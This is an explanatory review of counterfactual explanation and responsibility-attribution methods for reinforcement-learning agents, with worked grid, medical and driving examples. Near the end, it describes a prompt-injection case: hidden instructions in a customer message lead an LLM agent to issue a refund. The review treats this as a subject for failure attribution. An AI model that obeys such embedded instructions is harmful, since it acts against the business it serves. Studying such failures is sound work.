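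Using the minimum expected return can change which actions the explanation recommends. In the earlier example of two days of treatment, drug B on the first day gave the patient a 0.6 chance of being better on the second. Changing both days then had an expected return of 4.2, compared with 4 for changing only the second day. Suppose we know only that this chance, b, is between 0.3 and 0.8. Changing the first day and then choosing the best drug on the second has an expected return of −1 + 6b + 4(1 − b), or 3 + 2b. In the worst case this is 3.6, so it is better to change only the second day. Guaranteeing an expected return of 4 therefore takes one change, and no set of changes guarantees 4.2, although two changes would achieve it if the chance were 0.6.

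The tests showed a similar pattern. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed, particularly in the more predictable GridWorld and the aircraft task. Another test compared policies built from 100,000 episodes by their worst-case returns under the exact transition probabilities. In Frozen Lake, the robust policy averaged 34.6 and the Gumbel-max policy −4.80. In the more predictable GridWorld, the averages were 283 and 227. As before, the test measures what the robust policy maximises, so its advantage is expected. However, it lost surprisingly little by learning the probabilities from data, since a policy built from the exact ones averaged 34.7 in Frozen Lake and 283 in the GridWorld.

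In the earlier example of the agent that walked into a fire, changing one action kept most of the alternative paths out of the fire, but none reached the goal without a second change.

The researchers generated these paths in the least favourable world the bounds allowed. In any other world within the bounds, the policy's expected return would be at least as high. The guarantee covers only the expected return, so any single path can still miss the goal.

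### The case for choosing one model

Choosing one causal model gives a definite answer. A therapist and a colleague can discuss one alternative course of treatment, but they may find little to discuss in a range from 0.4 to 1.0. A single model also generates complete alternative episodes, which Oberst and Sontag needed for their sepsis replays. They point out that the Gumbel-max model works with any discrete set of transition probabilities and is simple to sample from, but they acknowledge that data cannot distinguish it from other models with the same transition probabilities.

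Those replays were useful even though the model's predictions were wrong. The choice of model matters much more when someone will use the answer to blame a doctor or to tell a family that a death was avoidable.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, accepts that the choice between counterfactual models is arbitrary and that no experiment could prove it wrong, but argues that people should make it openly. In one example, two models fit the same randomised trial but give different results for a patient called Alice. She receives a dose of 4 and has a health score of 5, when the average at that dose is 7.8. The average at a dose of 6 is 9.7. One model assumes that she would be equally far below average at the higher dose, which gives a score of 6.9. The other assumes that people who do badly at one dose do correspondingly well at the other, which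 gives 12.6.

The example also applies to methods for continuous states that add noise to a prediction, because these methods assume the first pattern. De Lara's method keeps the choice of pattern separate from the results that experiments can test, so an analyst can change one without affecting the other.

The statistician Philip Dawid took a stricter view in 2000, according to De Lara. He called such counterfactuals "metaphysical" and advised limiting causal analysis to the effects of interventions. De Lara replies that the usual definitions of harm, credit and individual fairness depend on counterfactuals, so abandoning counterfactuals would leave questions about all three unanswered.

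Fast sampling is now a weaker argument for the Gumbel-max model. In the five tasks of their first study, Lally and colleagues calculated the bounds 4 to 251 times faster than they estimated Gumbel-max probabilities. In Frozen Lake, the bounds took 0.4 seconds and the Gumbel-max estimates took 100. But the bounds can be too wide to support any conclusion, and the narrower versions depend on assumptions that are also hard to test.

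### What evidence could narrow the range

Sometimes an experiment can answer the question almost directly. To learn whether B would have cured the patients A did not cure, doctors could give B to a random sample of them now. Tian and Pearl suggest a trial of this kind for people who have survived without a drug and are thinking of taking it. Such a trial works only if the factors that determine a person's response stay the same between the two treatments. Tian and Pearl consider this assumption reasonable for genetic and physical characteristics but less so for economic systems, where conditions change quickly. The method would not work for the delivery robot, because the robot would meet a different gust on a second attempt.

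People's own choices are another source of evidence. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives a made-up example in which a trial finds that 49% survive with a drug and 21% without it, among both men and women. The trial alone implies that the drug would save between 28% and 49% of each group. A survey then finds that 70% of each group choose the drug when free to decide. Among men, 70% survive whether they take it or not. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who don't.

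When men choose whether to take the drug, 70% survive, but only 21% would survive if nobody took it. The drug must therefore save at least 49% of men. It cannot save more, because only 49% survive when everyone takes it. Since the net benefit in the trial is 28 percentage points, the drug must also kill 21% of men.

Any woman the drug would save either took it and survived or avoided it and died. These groups make up 19% and 9% of women, so the drug saves at most 28%. The trial showed that it saves at least 28%, so it saves exactly 28% and kills none.

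The survey also shows that monotonicity fails for men. If the drug never killed any of them, their survival rate under free choice would lie between the trial's 21% and 49%, and it does not. For women, the trial and the survey together show that the drug kills none, so monotonicity holds.

Mueller and Pearl chose numbers that give exact answers. They also assume a perfect trial and that people respond to a drug in the same way whether they choose it or are assigned it. Their method depends on people knowing something about their own condition that the researchers have not recorded. Most artificial agents have no such knowledge. If an agent's policy depends only on the recorded state, its choices contain no further evidence about chance events. Doctors see more than they record, but this also biases transition probabilities estimated from their records. Lally and colleagues leave this problem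 to future work.

More detailed measurements can help too. Mueller, Li and Pearl (2021), in *Causes of Effects*, show that knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the bounds, sometimes considerably. Suppose half of the patients in the original example carry a genetic marker:

| | A cures | B cures | Chance that B would have cured a patient whom A failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 10% | 90% | 0.89–1.0 |
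| Without the marker | 90% | 50% | 0–1.0 |
| All patients | 50% | 70% | 0.8–1.0 |

Nine in ten of the patients whom A fails carry the marker, so the range shrinks from 0.4–1.0 to 0.8–1.0 even for a patient whose marker status is unknown. This rules out 0.4, the answer under monotonicity. B cures far fewer of the patients without the marker than A does, so it cannot cure everyone whom A cures.

Available experiments cannot settle every counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realizable if physical operations can produce samples from it. Those samples must preserve how different counterfactuals for the same individual depend on one another. Researchers cannot give one patient both treatments at the same moment, but they often have more control over a simulated agent. If the delivery robot's simulator logs every gust and its code specifies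 how a gust affects each move, they can replay the fall with "up" in place of "right" and see what would have happened, without needing bounds.

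## How one changed action spreads through later steps

After one action in an episode changes, the agent still has to choose the actions that follow. It can repeat the recorded actions, follow its own policy from the new state, or act as well as possible from there. This choice can affect whether the changed action leads to a better outcome than the original.

### Three ways to continue

A robot starts at (0,0) on a grid, where the first number is the column and the second is the row, counting upwards. The goal is at (2,1), and every move works. In the recorded episode, the robot goes right, right and up, and arrives in three steps. Suppose its first move had been "up" instead:

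| After going up, the robot | Moves | Final cell | Actions that differ from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the recorded actions | up, right, up | (1,2) | 1 |
| follows its own policy | up, right, right | (2,1), the goal | 2 |
| acts as well as possible | up, right, right | (2,1), the goal | 2 |

Going up makes the robot miss the goal if its later moves stay as recorded, but makes no difference if the robot can adjust those moves.

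Whether later actions stay as recorded or the policy chooses them again also affects what counts as a cause. Lally and colleagues relate their method to actual causes. An actual cause is a smallest set of actions that, if changed while all other actions stayed as recorded, would have altered the outcome. By this test, going right at the first step was a cause of the robot's success, even though the robot would still have succeeded if it had gone another way and then followed its policy.

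The last two rows of the table match because the robot already has a good policy. A half-trained robot might have learned only the route along the bottom row. After going up, it would come back down and then go right, right and up, reaching the goal in five steps. Going up would look like a mistake, although the robot could still have reached the goal in three steps. Letting an agent continue with its own policy therefore tests both the action and the agent's ability to make use of it.

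If an agent's policy is optimal, changing one action and then following that policy cannot raise the expected return. Comparing the original action with an alternative can show how much worse the alternative would have been.

### How much of the effect passes through later actions

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) divides the effect of a changed action into the part that passes through the later actions of everyone involved and the part that passes through the state of the world. In one example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated sepsis patient, and the treatment fails. Under the paper's causal model, it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10 and given a drug that raises blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. The paper attributes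 0.374 of this to how the clinician and the AI would have responded afterwards, and 0.446 to the change in the patient's state.

The grid shows how such a division works. Score 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for missing it, and combine each first move with each set of later moves:

| First move | Later moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| right | right, up (as recorded) | 1 |
| up | right, up (as recorded) | 0 |
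| right | right, right (the policy's moves after "up") | 0 |
| up | right, right (the policy's moves after "up") | 1 |

The total effect of going up is 0, because the robot reaches the goal either way. Changing only the first move lowers the score by 1, and so does changing only the later moves. These two effects add up to −2 instead of the total effect of 0, because each set of later moves works with only one first move.

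To get parts that add up, Triantafyllou and colleagues change the later actions first and then the original action. On the grid, this order gives −1 for the robot's responses and +1 for its position. The opposite order gives −1 for the position and +1 for the responses, which seems more natural here because the robot was knocked off its route and then recovered. The opposite order could also have given a different division in the sepsis case.

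### Showing people where a deviation leads

Some methods explain a choice by simulating an alternative and comparing the results. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, let the user propose a different course of action, such as going right as far as the wall and then up. They build a policy that follows the proposal at first and gradually returns to what the agent has learned. To do this, they add a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user proposed. The rewards used to train this bonus have the weight

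$$w=e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$$

where d is the distance from the state the user asked about and σ sets how quickly the proposal fades. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of σ and about 0.0001 at 3σ. The method then simulates both policies and lists the consequences that only one of them has, such as falling into a trap.

When the environment involves chance, van der Waa and colleagues suggest either following the most likely result at each step or modelling all the possible results. Following only the most likely result can hide risk. At every step of the delivery robot's trip, the most likely result is that no gust blows, so the simulation would never show a fall, even though the robot falls into the ditch on about half of its trips.

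In a pilot survey, 82 people chose between pairs of example explanations. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the agent's whole policy and gave plenty of information. The researchers note that explanations of one action may have seemed trivial because the task was so simple. The survey also measured preferences rather than understanding.

An explanation that shows only how two policies differ isn't necessarily easier to use than a complete description. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that people generally did better with a complete description of a policy than with a description of how it differed from a known one, provided the complete description was the same length or shorter. When it was longer, they did no worse.

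*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that makes an agent take its second-best action and then lets it follow its own policy for seven steps. A video shows the real and alternative paths together.

Two studies tested COViz with three agents that drove on a simulated highway. Each agent earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants watched four situations per agent and judged which of two behaviours the agent prioritised. The explanations were COViz videos, bars showing how much each type of reward contributed to the value of an action, or both together. In the first study, each of the 115 participants saw one of these three kinds of explanation throughout. In the second, 49 participants saw all three.

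| Explanation | Correct answers, first study | Correct answers, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips of the agent only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second study, where participants always saw the combination last, but it cannot explain the result of the first. If participants had only two answers to choose from, COViz alone scored below the 50% expected from guessing, although Amitai and colleagues describe it as better than guessing. The study therefore supports showing outcomes alongside reasons, but offers little support for showing outcomes alone. Yet when participants ranked the explanations by preference, 28 of the 49 put COViz first and 26 put the combination last.

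Amitai and colleagues also found that one changed action often has no lasting effect. At first, they chose situations in which the agent's Q-values for different actions were far apart. There, the agent had a strong reason to undo the change, so the two paths in the video were almost identical. They then switched to situations in which the two paths led to states of very different value after seven steps. The number of steps is a compromise, because a short video may end before the paths separate, while a long one increasingly shows the results of later decisions. They suggest forcing several alternative actions in a row, which would bring COViz closer to van der Waa and colleagues' method.

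### Testing a whole episode, one deviation at a time

Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, use deviations to justify a whole episode. To find an episode that represents the agent at its best, they rate each state by the gap between the Q-values of its best and worst actions, multiplied by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and average these ratings over the episode. From the top-rated episodes, they take the one with the best result. At each state in that episode, they then forbid the recorded action and let the agent continue with its policy.

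They used episodes from throughout training, so the collection included both good and bad ones. In Acrobot, a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a given height in as few steps as possible. LunarLander, the spacecraft-landing game, lasts at most 1,000 steps. The five top-rated episodes had these averages:

| Rating | Acrobot: steps | LunarLander: reward | LunarLander: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
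| Gap in Q-values only | 70.0 | 117 | 1,000 |
| Gap in Q-values and closeness to the goal | 68.8 | 207 | 319 |

The new rating made little difference in Acrobot, but in LunarLander it led to successful landings being chosen instead of flights that ran out of time. Every deviation from the episode chosen with the new rating did worse than that episode, taking more steps in Acrobot and earning less reward in LunarLander. Some deviations from the episode chosen with the old rating did better than the episode itself.

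This is weaker evidence for the agent's choices than it seems. The researchers picked the episode partly for its good result, so most alternatives were likely to compare badly with it. They also changed only one action at a time, so if a better route required two unfamiliar moves in a row, the agent might have turned back after the first, as the half-trained robot does on the grid. Clifford and colleagues add that the method is less informative for fully trained agents, whose episodes are nearly all equally good.

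### When the record stops informing the alternative

Kazemi and colleagues point out that the recorded chance events can become irrelevant as the altered episode diverges from the recorded one. The calculation may then give ordinary interventional probabilities, even though the user asked about one particular episode.

The Gumbel-max model gives each possible next state its own noise variable. A recorded step provides information only about the noise for states that could have come next. If the altered state and action can lead only to other states, the noise for those states keeps its prior distribution. Kazemi and colleagues prove that the counterfactual probabilities then equal the interventional ones.

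Suppose each move on the grid now has a 0.2 chance of failing, which leaves the robot where it is. At the second step of the record, the robot is at (1,0) and tries to go right, so it can end up only at (1,0) or (2,0). In the altered episode, it tries the same move from (0,1), so it can end up only at (0,1) or (1,1). The two pairs have no cell in common, so the Gumbel-max model gives the altered move its usual 0.8 chance of success whether the recorded move worked or failed.

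As with the delivery robot's gust, another causal model could give a different answer, for example one in which a power cut stopped the recorded move and would have stopped the altered one too. Lally and colleagues use stability and monotonicity assumptions to narrow the range of answers, but these have no effect when, as here, the two steps have no possible outcome in common.

### Forcing the alternative to stay near the record

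Kazemi and colleagues say that the record influences an altered step if at least one next state is possible in both episodes. Write s and a for the recorded state and action at step t, and s′ and a′ for the altered ones. The condition is

$$\{x:P(x\mid s_t,a_t)>0\}\cap\{x:P(x\mid s'_t,a'_t)>0\}\neq\varnothing$$

This is a yes-or-no test. A shared outcome with a 1% probability counts as much as one with a 90% probability.

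Requiring influence at every step can leave almost no alternatives. A looser version requires only that, from any point in the altered episode, an influenced step can be reached within h steps. A larger h allows more drift. The condition counts as met at any point where fewer than h steps remain.

To apply the rule, they list every state that could have followed each recorded step, then search backwards for all states that can reach one of these within h steps. They delete all other states from the model, along with any action that might lead to a deleted state. Finally, they search the remaining model for the best policy with a limited number of changed actions, much as Tsirtsis and colleagues do.

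They tested the method on a four-by-four grid with a dangerous cell, a model of an epidemic, and Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. The number of states that survived the deletion shows how restrictive each setting was, counting the same state at different steps separately:

| Value of h | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | No restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 12 | 15 | 15 | 147 | 182 | 192 |
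| Epidemic | 8 | 43 | 157 | 210 | not tested | 19,355 |
| Sepsis | 11 | 14 | 3,477 | 4,055 | 5,884 | 6,996 |

On the grid, the recorded agent entered the dangerous cell at step 3 of an 11-step episode and could not leave. With h at 6 or below, no allowed policy did better. With h at 7, the agent could reach the goal and earn the highest possible return. Kazemi and colleagues present this as an optimal alternative that the record still influences. But at that setting, the definition automatically treats the last seven of the 11 steps as influenced, so most of the successful route may have nothing in common with the record.

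The sepsis results depended on how badly the recorded treatment had gone. For a patient who had neither died nor gone home by the end, setting h to 3 was enough to reach the best return. For an episode with a catastrophic outcome, the altered treatment had to differ much more from the recorded one before it could do better. The restriction therefore limits improvement most after the failures that people most want to explain.

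In the epidemic, one person out of ten was infected at the start and 20 vaccines were available, but the recorded policy did nothing for seven steps. Vaccinating an infected person removes the infection in this model, so the obvious explanation is that vaccinating that person at the first step would have ended the epidemic. The algorithm found this explanation once the researchers lifted the restriction. The restriction had ruled it out because, with nobody infected, the altered episode could not share a state with the record, in which someone was always infected.

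### A defect or the right answer?

Kazemi and colleagues treat lost influence as an error because the explanation is no longer about the individual case. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) supports a similar standard, warning that the comparison no longer isolates the decision's effect if the background circumstances change along with the decision.

Sometimes, though, the record contains no more useful information. Suppose a different drug would have let a patient go home on day 3, but the patient actually spent ten days in intensive care. We can't use a ventilator fault on day 7 to infer how the patient would have fared at home that day. The best available estimate is then the average for similar patients at home. Restricting the search to treatments that keep the patient in intensive care would make the record more relevant, but only by excluding the better outcome.

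In other cases, relevant information is lost. An unusually strong response to a drug on day 1 may reveal a lasting trait of the patient's body that would also matter on day 3 at home. The causal model that Kazemi and colleagues use has separate noise for each step, so it uses the day 1 response only to work out what else could have happened on day 1. Keeping the altered episode close to the recorded one does not fix this. The model would need to include the patient's sensitivity to the drug in the state, or use a noise variable that lasts for the whole episode.

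These problems grow with episode length. If an altered episode had a 10% chance at each step of permanently losing all overlap with the record, about 35% would still overlap after ten steps and only 0.5% after 50. An explanation that changes an early action in a long episode may therefore consist mostly of averages, while one that changes a late action remains largely about the recorded case. The expected return combines steps that overlap with the record and steps that don't into one number, so it does not show how much of an explanation is about the recorded case.

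Drift ends if the altered episode returns to the recorded state at the same step, and the episode then matches the record until another action differs. The half-trained robot that goes up and comes back down is at (0,0) again after two steps, but the recorded robot is already at (2,0) by then, so the half-trained robot cannot resume using the recorded luck.

Kazemi and colleagues' overlap test could be more useful for labeling steps than for restricting the search. It needs only the transition probabilities, so software could search for the best explanation without limiting drift, then mark the steps where the record has no influence. In the epidemic, the user would see that vaccinating the first patient was the best change and that everything after it came from the general model.

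## Whether the explanation is of the agent's choice or of the result

The vaccination example shows how to get a better result in the simulated epidemic, but not why the policy did nothing at first. In the loan case, the statement "The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £36,000" both describes the bank's rule and gives the applicant an income to aim for.

### Explaining and correcting

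Gajcin argues that explaining an agent's result is different from explaining its choice. Suppose a self-driving car crashes, and the explanation is that a lower speed would have avoided the crash. This shows that high speed can lead to crashes on the road, but not why the agent drove fast. It may have misjudged the distance to the next car, or assumed that the car in front was moving fast enough to leave room. The car's speed is a product of the agent's policy, unlike an applicant's income, which is separate from the bank's model. Gajcin adds that a correction always uses actions the agent would not have chosen, so it cannot represent or explain the agent's behaviour.

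By this reasoning, RACCER's paths would not help to explain the policy either, since they also consist largely of actions the agent would not choose, such as the delivery robot's trip to the charger. But they do help, because they end in a state where the policy picks the other action. A correction instead ends with an avoided crash, which is a fact about the environment.

The example of the crash is more convincing. Two cars can drive identically and crash identically for different reasons, and the same correction fits both. The agents' value estimates can tell them apart. Suppose that keeping its speed earns a car 10 points but leads to a crash 40% of the time, while slowing down earns 6 points and is always safe. A misinformed car believes that the risk is only 5%. A reckless car knows the risk, but its designers set a low penalty for crashing:

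| | Misinformed car | Reckless car |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a crash | 20 | 5 |
| Its estimate for keeping its speed | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Its estimate for slowing down | 6 | 6 |
| True average for keeping its speed | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| True average for slowing down | 6 | 6 |

Both cars keep their speed because their estimates favour it. The misinformed car's estimate is 7 points too high, so more training on near-misses might help. The reckless car's estimates are correct, and slowing down would lower its expected return, so its designers need to change the rewards. A correction can therefore help explain a choice when it comes with the agent's own estimates for both actions. This fits the highway studies of COViz, where people did best when they saw outcomes and reward bars together.

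Value estimates explain an agent's choice only if the agent uses them to choose. Some agents take the action with the highest Q-value. In others, one network picks the actions and another estimates values only to guide training, so those estimates are weaker evidence of what drove a choice.

It also matters whether the alternative would have gone better or worse. Training favours actions with higher returns, so if slowing down would have gone worse, that is part of why a well-trained car keeps its speed. If slowing down would have gone better, that cannot be why the car kept its speed, so counterfactuals about results explain an agent's choice least when the agent has failed.

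### What can differ, and what it can change

In a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision, only the features on the form can differ, and only the model's output can change as a result. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley et al., 2021) sets out more possibilities for an agent, based on a psychological model of how people explain behaviour. What the agent perceives and what others expect of it shape its current priorities. Those priorities determine its goal, which leads to an action. The outcome depends on the action and on events outside the agent's control.

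Gajcin uses this framework to list five things that a counterfactual explanation could vary:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| State feature | With a full battery, the delivery robot would have gone up. |
| Goal | A taxi takes a long route to collect another passenger. If its goal had been to deliver the current one, it would have taken the short route. |
| Objective | If the car had put safety above speed, it would have slowed down and avoided the crash. |
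| Outside event | If nothing had blocked the short route, the car would have taken it. |
| Social expectation | If nobody had expected the robot to hold the door, it would have hurried through. |

The explanation can also address different outcomes, such as an action, a plan or a whole policy. A passenger is unlikely to ask why a car changed its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it chose a particular route. Users could also define their own outcomes, such as breaking a speed limit.

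The formal definition in Gajcin's thesis treats an outcome as any function of the state. The definition covers an action or a crash but not a whole policy, because a fixed policy is the same rule in every state. A different policy requires changing something other than the state. The methods in the thesis change only state features and explain only single actions.

It is unclear what a small change to a goal would be. Gajcin's definition selects the most recent likely state in which the chosen variable has another value. For the taxi, this measures how soon it could have a different goal, not how different that goal is. Delivering the current passenger and driving to the seaside would be equally close if the taxi could switch to either in one step. We could instead count the states in which two goals lead to different actions, but that count depends on the policy as well as the goals.

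Objectives with numerical weights are more like the features of a loan application. Suppose a car gives safety a weight of w and speed a weight of 1 − w. Keeping its speed scores 10 for speed and −8 for safety, while slowing down scores 6 and 0. Slowing down is better when

$$6(1-w) > 10(1-w)-8w$$

which means that w must be above 1/3. For a car with a weight of 0.2, the smallest change is an increase of just over 0.13. But if the designers measured safety on a scale ten times as large, the threshold would be about 0.05, so the size of the change depends on the units. The car must also be able to accept new weights. If it learned with fixed ones, changing them means training it again, and the new policy may differ in many situations that have nothing to do with the crash.

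### The smallest change to a policy

Deshmukh and colleagues vary the policy itself. Their method, COUNTERPOL, looks for the policy π that minimises

$$|J(\pi)-R_{\text{target}}|+k\,D_{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, π₀ is the original policy and k is the weight of the distance term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the method averages it over the states the new policy visits. If a car can only brake or not brake, and the original policy brakes with probability 0.2, raising this to 0.3 gives a divergence of 0.03 and raising it to 0.5 gives 0.19.

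The method runs the current policy for a few episodes, estimates its return and adjusts the network to reduce the total. The distance term can hold the policy so close to the original that it never reaches the target. After a fixed number of adjustments, the method therefore replaces π₀ in the formula with the current policy and continues. This weakens the claim that the change is minimal, because many short steps can end far from the starting point. Deshmukh and colleagues report the number of policy updates but not the final policy's distance from the original.

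The method came close to its target returns in three simple control tasks. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the starting policy had an average return of 368. For targets of 50, 250 and 450, the new policies averaged 48, 246 and 454. Deshmukh and colleagues observe that closer targets generally took fewer updates, but in CartPole the target of 250 took 1,340 updates, while the more distant target of 50 took only 108.

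The paper also proves that if the target is the highest possible return, its method is equivalent to trust-region training, a standard way to improve a policy in small steps. In that case, the "explanation" is just a better-trained agent.

In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, the original policy had an average return of 50. It descended slowly, dropped quickly after about half the distance and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target return of 100, the new policy descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 0, it started fast, fell freely and landed outside the flags. In another task, a two-legged robot originally walked with its right leg kneeling. A higher target made it walk upright and faster, while a lower one made it kneel more and drag itself along.

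These comparisons show which habits lower the agent's score, but not why it learned them. The method's output is also another neural network, so someone has to watch both policies to spot the differences. Deshmukh and colleagues did this themselves and report no user study.

Some unwanted habits barely affect the return. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* for 10% of requests. The song's frequency needs explaining, rather than any single choice of it. They define a behaviour as any number calculated from the policy's action probabilities, such as the share of requests that get this song, and propose giving COUNTERPOL a target for that number instead of for the return.

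This proposal would shift the explanation from the agent's results to its choices. However, the nearest policy that plays the song less often just plays every other song slightly more, which only restates the complaint. Rachum and colleagues do not implement the proposal. They also pool three surveys of explanation methods and count 105 papers about single actions, 192 about whole policies, and only 11 about what mattered in an episode.

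### Questions in ordinary language

Users may not know which kind of explanation they need. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) use language models to interpret a user's question, choose a suitable tool and describe the result. They tested the system on a simulation in which an agent controls two pumps to keep the water in two of four connected tanks at set levels.

A user can ask about a single action, such as running one pump at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. They can also ask about a style of behaviour, such as a more conservative agent, or a completely different policy, such as a controller that only switches the pumps on and off. For a new policy, a language model writes the code. For a style, the system adjusts the recorded actions with the formula

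$$a'_t=a'_{t-1}+\alpha\,(a_t-a'_{t-1})$$

where aₜ is the recorded voltage and a′ₜ the new one. If the voltage was 2 and the recorded agent raised it to 6, a conservative α of 0.3 raises it only to 3.2, while an aggressive α of 1.5 raises it to 8. The system does not search for the nearest alternative, since the user's wording determines how large the change is.

Kim and colleagues generated 90 questions and tested whether language models chose the right tool for each. GPT-4.1 chose correctly for 97.5% with a few examples in its prompt and 96.6% without them. The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, chose correctly for 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors were on questions about style, such as "keep the same action", which another tool could often have handled too. These figures measure whether the system understood the question. The study involved no users, so it did not test whether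 the answers helped anyone.

In one test, the user asked what would happen if the agent did the opposite. The water level in one tank responded better at first, but the level in the other got worse and overall control suffered. This reasonably explains a well-trained agent's choice, because the alternative was worse. The system can also divide the expected return by type of reward and by time, but it gets these values from simulated runs, not from the agent's own estimates. For the misinformed car, it would correctly report that keeping the same speed was worth 2 points, but it would not show that the car had estimated 9.

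### Responsibility among several agents

When several agents contribute to a bad result, people may want to know who was responsible. Triantafyllou and colleagues look for actual causes instead of the nearest alternative. Under the simplest definition, the but-for test, a set of actions caused a result if changing all of them would have prevented it but changing only some would not. Two actions can therefore form a cause even if changing a different, single action would also have prevented the result. In one five-round card game that ended in a draw, they found 19 minimal ways two team-mates could have won.

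The but-for test gives odd answers when later actions depend on earlier ones. In one example, an assassin poisons a victim's water on the first of two visits. If the water had still been clean on the second visit, the assassin would have poisoned it then. Saving the victim requires changing what happens on both visits, so the test counts the assassin's decision not to add poison on the second visit as part of the cause of death.

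Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition avoids this by allowing other actions to stay as recorded. If the assassin still does nothing on the second visit, the first poisoning alone is the cause. But the definition fails when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water and the assassin, who sees this, poisons the wine. With the assassin's action held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause, even though the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead.

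Triantafyllou and colleagues start with a but-for cause and check what each agent would have known in the alternative world. An action remains part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it; otherwise, it is a background condition. This test makes the first poisoning a cause and the second visit a background condition, and it clears the bodyguard.

An earlier method scores an agent's responsibility by dividing the number of its actions in the cause by the total number of actions that must change, including conditions. The persistent assassin would get 1/2, while an assassin who would have tried only once would get 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own conditions out of the total, so both assassins get 1. An agent therefore cannot reduce its responsibility by being ready to do more harm.

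They tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. With six cards, the two team-mates took 12 actions in total. In at least half of these games, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted as causes two or more actions that the new definition treats as conditions. Correcting this and other kinds of disagreement changed the team-mates' responsibility scores by a total of up to 50–112%, depending on the scoring method. The calculation requires knowing each agent's policy and every chance event, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

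Blame also depends on what a person could have foreseen. In the simulated sepsis case, the clinician could have overruled the AI system and probably prevented the treatment from failing. In later work, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the clinician might have foreseen the effect on the patient but not how the AI would respond afterwards. Leaving out the AI's responses gives the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the action. This percentage depends on the causal model and on the judgement that the clinician could not have predicted the AI's behaviour.

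Developers face a similar problem with teams of language-model agents. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) also distinguishes a planner that persists with a failing approach from an agent that carries out a sound plan badly. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a language model judges from the log which step was decisive, without rerunning anything. On a benchmark introduced in 2025, language models making such judgements identified the right step only about 14% of the time.

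Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reruns the agent instead. In the main example, a customer's message contains hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah's method reruns the agent from each step with fresh random choices. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 60% of attempts. Repeating the lookup reduces the chance of a refund from 100% to 60%, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Repeating the decision has the same effect, while repeating the step that issues the refund has none. Shah therefore attributes the refund to the decision, the last step at which a fresh attempt makes a clear difference.

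The earliest-correction rule could select the lookup as the responsible step instead, since asking a supervisor at that point would also have prevented the refund. Shah's method also fails if the agent obeys the hidden instructions every time, because no fresh attempt changes the result and so no step appears responsible. Forcing the agent to refuse would prevent the refund, but the fault lies in the policy rather than in one unlucky choice. In Shah's tests on small artificial models with known causes, the method found the right step.

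### Which definition suits which question

The definitions of a nearby world suit different users because some describe the agent's choices and others describe results:

| Task | Most suitable definition | Main reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a policy | Edited state | It can test one feature at a time, even in situations that normal play never produces | The flaw may never matter in practice |
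| Predicting an agent | Reachable state | It shows choices in situations that could arise | Some reachable states are very unlikely |
| Reviewing a past case | Changed action | It identifies decisions that could have improved the result | The answer depends on a causal model, or on bounds that may be wide |
| Assigning blame | Changed action, with actual causes in place of a limit on changes | It takes account of how agents respond to one another | It also requires a judgement about what each agent could have known |

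COUNTERPOL is useful for debugging when the complaint is about poor returns rather than one decision. Lally and colleagues' method suits a reviewer of a past case who wants the fewest changes that guarantee a chosen expected return. To learn why an artificial agent made the original decision, the reviewer also needs the agent's value estimates or an edited-state test.

User studies cover only the first two rows of this table. Nobody has tested whether explanations of past cases improve later decisions. The work on responsibility relies on examples and simulations, so it is unclear whether people would find its verdicts fair.

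Most of the studies also used simple tasks and people without relevant expertise. Gajcin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grids and Atari games. This leaves out the work on therapy and intensive-care records, but those studies examined human decisions, not an artificial agent's. Gajcin's thesis describes a more realistic study, in which chess players solved puzzles with and without a map of the important pieces.

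No study has tested whether people mistake a correction for an explanation. Researchers could show participants crashes by the misinformed and reckless cars, along with the correction, the cars' value estimates, or both. Participants would then decide whether each car needed more training or different rewards, and predict what it would do on a new road. If those who saw only the correction felt they understood the cars but chose the wrong repair, Gajcin's distinction would matter in practice too.
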